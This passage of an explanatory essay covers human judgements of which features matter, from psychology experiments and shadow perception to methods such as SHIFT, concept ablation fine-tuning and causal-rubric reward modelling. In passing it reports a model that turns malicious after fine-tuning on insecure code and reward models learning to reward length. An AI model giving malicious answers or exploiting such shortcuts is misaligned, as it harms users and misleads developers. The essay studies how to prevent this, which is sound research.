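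To test it, Lien and Cheng asked 96 students to imagine applying for a job as a gardener's assistant. For each of 46 substances, which varied in colour and shape, the students saw how many out of ten plants bloomed after being fed it. Cool-coloured substances made plants bloom for half the students, and irregularly shaped ones did for the other half. In the colour group, the contrast was 0.46 for a single shade, 0.52 for a colour such as yellow, 0.67 for warm against cool, and 0.44 for any colour at all. Warm against cool had the highest contrast, so it was the right level by this criterion. It was not an obvious choice, since none of the 20 other students who sorted cards of the same substances by similarity began with warm and cool or with regular and irregular.

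The students then had to group a new substance with one of two familiar ones. When the new substance had a novel warm colour, 56% of the colour group put it with another warm-coloured substance, although the alternative had exactly the same shape as the new one. Only 2% of the shape group did so. When the new substance had a novel irregular shape, 69% of the shape group matched it by irregularity, compared with 6% of the colour group.

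Students then had to judge whether a new substance, irregular and warm-coloured, would work in the gardener's own yard. A friend of the gardener had used it abroad, where four of the five plants that received it bloomed, but either the substance or the new country could have been the cause. Students who had learned that irregular shapes work were confident that the substance would work in the yard, while those who had learned that cool colours work were mostly unsure. In a second experiment, with 56 students, the friend used two substances at once, so that one could explain the blooming. Students then rejected the other substance more firmly. People seem readier to dismiss a cue when they already know what else produced the effect.

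These results include only students who had used the feature that mattered to sort the substance they later rated. In the first experiment, 21% of the shape group and 29% of the colour group had not, and their ratings differed accordingly. How well people judge a new case therefore depends on what they learned from earlier ones.

The contrast criterion also has a weakness that the experiments did not test. The level of description it favours can depend on how common each cause is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lung cancer affects 20% of people who smoke brand A, 10% of those who smoke brand B and 1% of non-smokers. If a tenth of the population smokes each brand, the contrast is 0.14 for "smokes" and 0.18 for "smokes brand A". If four tenths smoke each brand, it is still 0.14 for "smokes" but 0.13 for "smokes brand A". The criterion now favours "smokes", although each group's cancer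 risk is the same as before. Grouping causes by their effects under intervention would give the same answer in both populations. If people do follow the contrast, their sense of the right level may depend on which cases they happened to meet.

### What people forget

In *Learning what matters* (2023), Shin and Gerstenberg tested whether people discard features that make no difference. They showed 482 people a machine that lit up when certain objects were on top of it. Each object was a cube or a cylinder, and either dark or light. In most versions of the task, only colour or only shape determined whether the machine lit up. After 16 rounds of predicting what the machine would do, people got a surprise question about which object they had just seen.

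If shape was what mattered, people who misremembered the object should have picked one with the right shape and wrong colour more often than one with the right colour and wrong shape. They did, but the difference narrowly missed significance when they had seen the machine's final result (*p* = 0.06). It was significant when they had not (*p* = 0.01), so people weren't simply remembering whether the machine had lit up. After only two rounds, people showed no such pattern and remembered the object better, despite having seen far less of the task.

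A second experiment, with 359 people, used videos of a block that slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions. People predicted whether it would cross a finish line between the second and third positions, and were also given a surprise question about exactly where it would stop. When the right answer was one of the two positions next to the line, an estimated 90% of wrong answers were on the correct side of it. The researchers then moved the line one place along and showed nearly the same videos to other people. When a block stopped at the second position, the first group was more likely to misremember it as stopping at the first, while the new group was more likely to misremember it as stopping at the third.

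Shin and Gerstenberg expected no bias after four videos, but it was already there, at about 73%. Still, the finish-line result is good evidence that what people retain depends on the question they have been answering. Such selective memory is efficient while the question stays the same, but an annotator who has spent a month marking cars may be a poor judge of what matters for deciding whether a car touches the ground.

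### A preference for stable causes

Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, found that people care about the stability of a causal relationship even when its average strength stays the same. This finding makes the proposal that a cue is legitimate when its link to the target is stable more attractive.

In their first experiment, 182 people read about zelmos, lizard-like animals on another planet that may get sore antennas from eating yona plants. Overall, eating yonas raised the proportion with sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. In one version, the increase was about the same whether the zelmos drank fresh or salty water. In the other, it was over 80 points with salty water and about zero with fresh. People agreed much less with the statement "eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore" in the second version.

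A second experiment, with 393 people, tested whether participants in the first had objected only because the claim was false of half the zelmos. It varied the share of zelmos that drank the kind of water that mattered from 30% to 70%. People preferred the stable relationship at every level, and the share did not reliably affect this preference.

The third experiment was about deciding whether to take a supplement. The 201 participants read that a year of folate supplements had doubled average bone density in a trial. Some read that folate worked equally well for carriers of two common gene variants, and others that it worked for carriers of only one. None of them knew which variant they carried. Participants were more willing to consider taking folate themselves when it worked for both groups of carriers (a difference of 0.42 standard deviations), but they were no more interested in a free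 brochure or in joining a trial.

Vasilyeva and her co-authors hold that people must value stability for itself, because the expected utility of taking folate was the same in both versions. That doesn't follow, because people may have been making a sensible decision about risk. If average bone density doubled and half the people gained nothing, the other half must have tripled theirs. The choice was between a certain doubling and an even chance of tripling, and the certain doubling is better if the first gain protects against fractures more than a second gain of the same size does.

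In all these experiments, the researchers gave people the results for each group, so people could see that the relationship varied. The experiments therefore show only that people value stability when they have evidence about it. Nobody could detect it from pooled data. All the participants were in the United States, so Bell and Wang's objection about narrow samples applies. The preference may develop with age. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues report shifts in how 141 children aged four to seven relied on stability.

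### People use shadows too

In 1997, Kersten, Mamassian and Knill showed people an animation of a ball in a box. The ball always followed the same path across the screen, and only the shadow's path changed. When the shadow moved horizontally, the ball seemed to rise off the floor. When it moved diagonally, the ball seemed to slide towards the back of the box. In *Cast Shadow Illusions*, Kersten and Mamassian describe a simpler version in which a square stays still while its shadow slides about, and the square appears to move in depth. People see this movement even though the square stays the same size in the image, where a square that really came closer would grow.

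A solid yellow slab in place of the ball's shadow had much the same effect, as long as it seemed to stay on the floor, so the cue need not look like a shadow. *Objects Versus Shadows as Influences on Perceived Object Motion* (Ouhnana and Kingdom, 2016) found that a second ball could also change the path people saw, though a shadow had a stronger effect.

Calculating an object's distance from its background using its shadow requires knowing the angle of the light. If a square's shadow falls 2 centimetres to one side of it, the square is 2 centimetres in front of the background when the light arrives at 45 degrees from the perpendicular, but only about 1.2 centimetres in front at 60 degrees. *Scaling depth from shadow offset* points out that people see a definite separation even without any information about the angle, so their visual system must be assuming something about the light.

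Such assumptions can fail. Kersten and Mamassian include a photograph, taken on a grey day, in which a man seems to float above a road because a dark wet patch looks like his shadow. This mistake is milder than the one MonoDepth made with the fridge, because people misjudge how high the man is but still see him. They use shadows to locate objects and have other ways of detecting them. Kersten and Mamassian report that shadows can even make objects harder to recognise, because a shadow's edge is easily mistaken for an object's edge. In human vision, as in road engineering, there is thus reason to treat the same shadow as evidence for one task and a nuisance for another.

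People also rarely notice that they are using shadows. If a developer asked someone to mark the parts of a photograph that show a car, they would probably leave out the shadow, even if they use it to judge the car's position. The methods below mostly collect what people say is relevant, which is not the same as what they rely on.

### Deleting internal features by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) let a person edit a classifier directly. The classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender predicted the labels as well as profession did, so more data of the same kind couldn't have separated the two.

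The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The activity inside such a model is a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person individually. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite this activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these items. For example, in biographies of women, one item promoted words associated with women.

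The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each internal feature were zero, and keep those that matter most. There were 67.
2. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the original data.

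They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table below, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the person's gender, and chance is 50%.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
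| Without the 55 features people judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Human judgement nearly matched training on the balanced data, and it did better for the worst-off group than automatically choosing the features that contributed most to predicting gender.

The human prior enters at the second step, as 67 judgements of relevance. If those judgements had been reversed, the same procedure would presumably have produced a gender classifier, which would have fitted the training data just as well.

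If someone wrongly deletes a useful feature, accuracy falls, though further training may recover some of it. If they miss a misleading feature, the classifier keeps using it. People can also judge only the features they can interpret. Marks and colleagues tried the same method with individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and people inspecting the features would not see a cue hidden in that remainder. The researchers say that SHIFT can be used without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they had chosen gender themselves. A harder test would be to give the features to somebody who didn't know what was wrong with the data.

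### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong rule. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, try to stop a model from learning it. They look for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them while fine-tuning is under way. If **h** is the activity at some point and **v** is a direction of length one, removing the concept means replacing **h** with

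**h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**,

which leaves everything except the part that lies along **v**. Since the model can't use the concept to fit the training examples, it has to fit them some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues tried this method on a model that turns malicious after learning to write insecure code. Malicious answers became a tenth as common, and the model did as well as before on the coding task. They also report that the method can reduce reliance on a misleading cue that is present in every fine-tuning example.

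*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the method entirely removed a model's reliance on gender in one task. In another task, the model saw more than one multiple-choice question at a time and had to learn to answer only the intended one. The method succeeded in only 10 of 16 scenarios there.

The prior here is the choice of directions to remove. If developers remove too few, the model can still learn the same rule another way, for example through a related concept that nobody listed. Removing too broad a concept prevents the model from learning its legitimate uses. If a developer removed the concept of sex while fine-tuning a model on medical records, the model would struggle to learn from them that a symptom can mean different things in men and women.

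The question task also shows that the prior may have little to do with facts. One question was the right one to answer only because the researchers had decided it was, whereas there is at least wide agreement about malicious answers.

### Listing what should count

People can instead specify which features a system should use. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies this approach to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length.

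The researchers had a language model name the attributes that ought to affect a reward model's score, such as accuracy. They then added two kinds of artificial pair to the training data. In a causal pair, one answer is a version of the other with a single attribute improved or made worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better one. To make a neutral pair, they attached two answers to a question that neither addresses and labelled the pair a "tie", since both answers are now useless. The reward model learns from these ties that other differences between the answers, such as length or formatting, should not affect the score.

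This is ingenious, but the tie label assumes that two answers are equally good if neither addresses the question. Suppose one answer politely explains how to boil an egg and the other gives the same explanation with an insult. If the question is about tax law, neither helps, but most people would still prefer not to be insulted. Labelling the pair a tie teaches the reward model that the insult doesn't matter. The same problem arises for any quality that matters regardless of the question. Causal pairs about politeness could correct this, if politeness is on the list.

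An incomplete list therefore has the opposite effect from the one it has in SHIFT, where people list bad features and any they forget stay in use. Here people list good features, and the neutral pairs push the reward model to ignore any they forget, though the original preferences may counteract this. A developer who worries most about shortcuts might accept that risk, but one who worries about losing subtle qualities has reason not to.

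It is also unclear whose judgement the list represents. The language model learned what makes a good answer largely from human writing, so its list is an indirect human prior and may repeat common opinions that nobody has checked. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) also relies on other models' judgement. It uses language and vision models to mark the parts of a picture that belong to meaningful concepts, then trains an image classifier so that its internal relevance maps match those parts. If the marking models treat a car as wheels, windows and doors, its shadow will count as background without anyone having decided that it should.

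### Contamination, evidence or instruction?

Many researchers would like to keep such judgements out of training as far as possible, because any assumption people put in may be mistaken, and a system limited to what people consider relevant can't discover that they were wrong. Some evidence supports this view. Physicists were wrong about length and time. In Lien and Cheng's first experiment, a quarter of the students failed to sort the substance they had to rate by the feature that mattered, although the data were tidy. Models restricted to the features that Nastl and Hardt judged causal did worse than models that used all the features.

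Yet training without the human prior still involves an assumption about which features matter. When several rules fit the data equally well, as they did for the CoinRun agent, training usually produces the one that is easiest to learn. There is less reason to trust this preference for easy rules than the human prior, because nobody chose it for the task.

A better reason for using human judgements is that they often contain evidence from outside the dataset. People have pushed, dropped and thrown many things, which is how they know that ants don't cause storms. Bayes' rule shows how much weight such knowledge deserves and how data can correct it. In Lin and colleagues' example, either shape or colour is the stable feature. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it is shape. Both accounts give any pooled dataset the same probability, so after a million pooled examples the person should still be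 90% sure. But suppose the data from the two environments are kept separate and the colour account is true. If those two accounts, with their exact figures, are the only candidates, about 260 examples would typically be enough to make the person 90% sure of colour.

A prior about stability should count heavily when all the data come from one source, and much less when they come from several. Agreement among people is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten annotators who learned about roads in the same sunny city are drawing on the same experience, and a language model trained on what they wrote adds little to it.

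Some judgements of relevance express what people want and aren't evidence about anything. Marks and colleagues write that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are *unintended*", and that how well they predict doesn't matter. In their example, a classifier distinguishes nurses from professors. Most nurses are women in many countries, so gender would help it guess who is a nurse almost anywhere it might be used. Gender stopped being predictive in the test only because the researchers had balanced the numbers of men and women. The criterion of stability would therefore have allowed the classifier to use gender. The reason to remove gender is that people don't want a male nurse to be taken for a professor because he is a man.

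Measuring accuracy can show how much accuracy is lost by following such a wish, but it can't show that the wish is mistaken. "Minimize human priors" is therefore reasonable advice about factual assumptions that can be tested, but bad advice about what a system is for. A method like SHIFT collects both kinds of judgement by asking only whether a feature is relevant to the task. One reviewer may delete a feature because she expects it to fail at the next hospital, and another because he thinks no hospital should use it. If the feature turns out to work well at the next hospital, the first reviewer should restore it, but the second need not. Developers could distinguish the two kinds of judgement by recording the reason for each deletion.

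They would still have to check that a deletion worked. Marks and colleagues could do this because they had biographies of male nurses and female professors, which the training data lacked.
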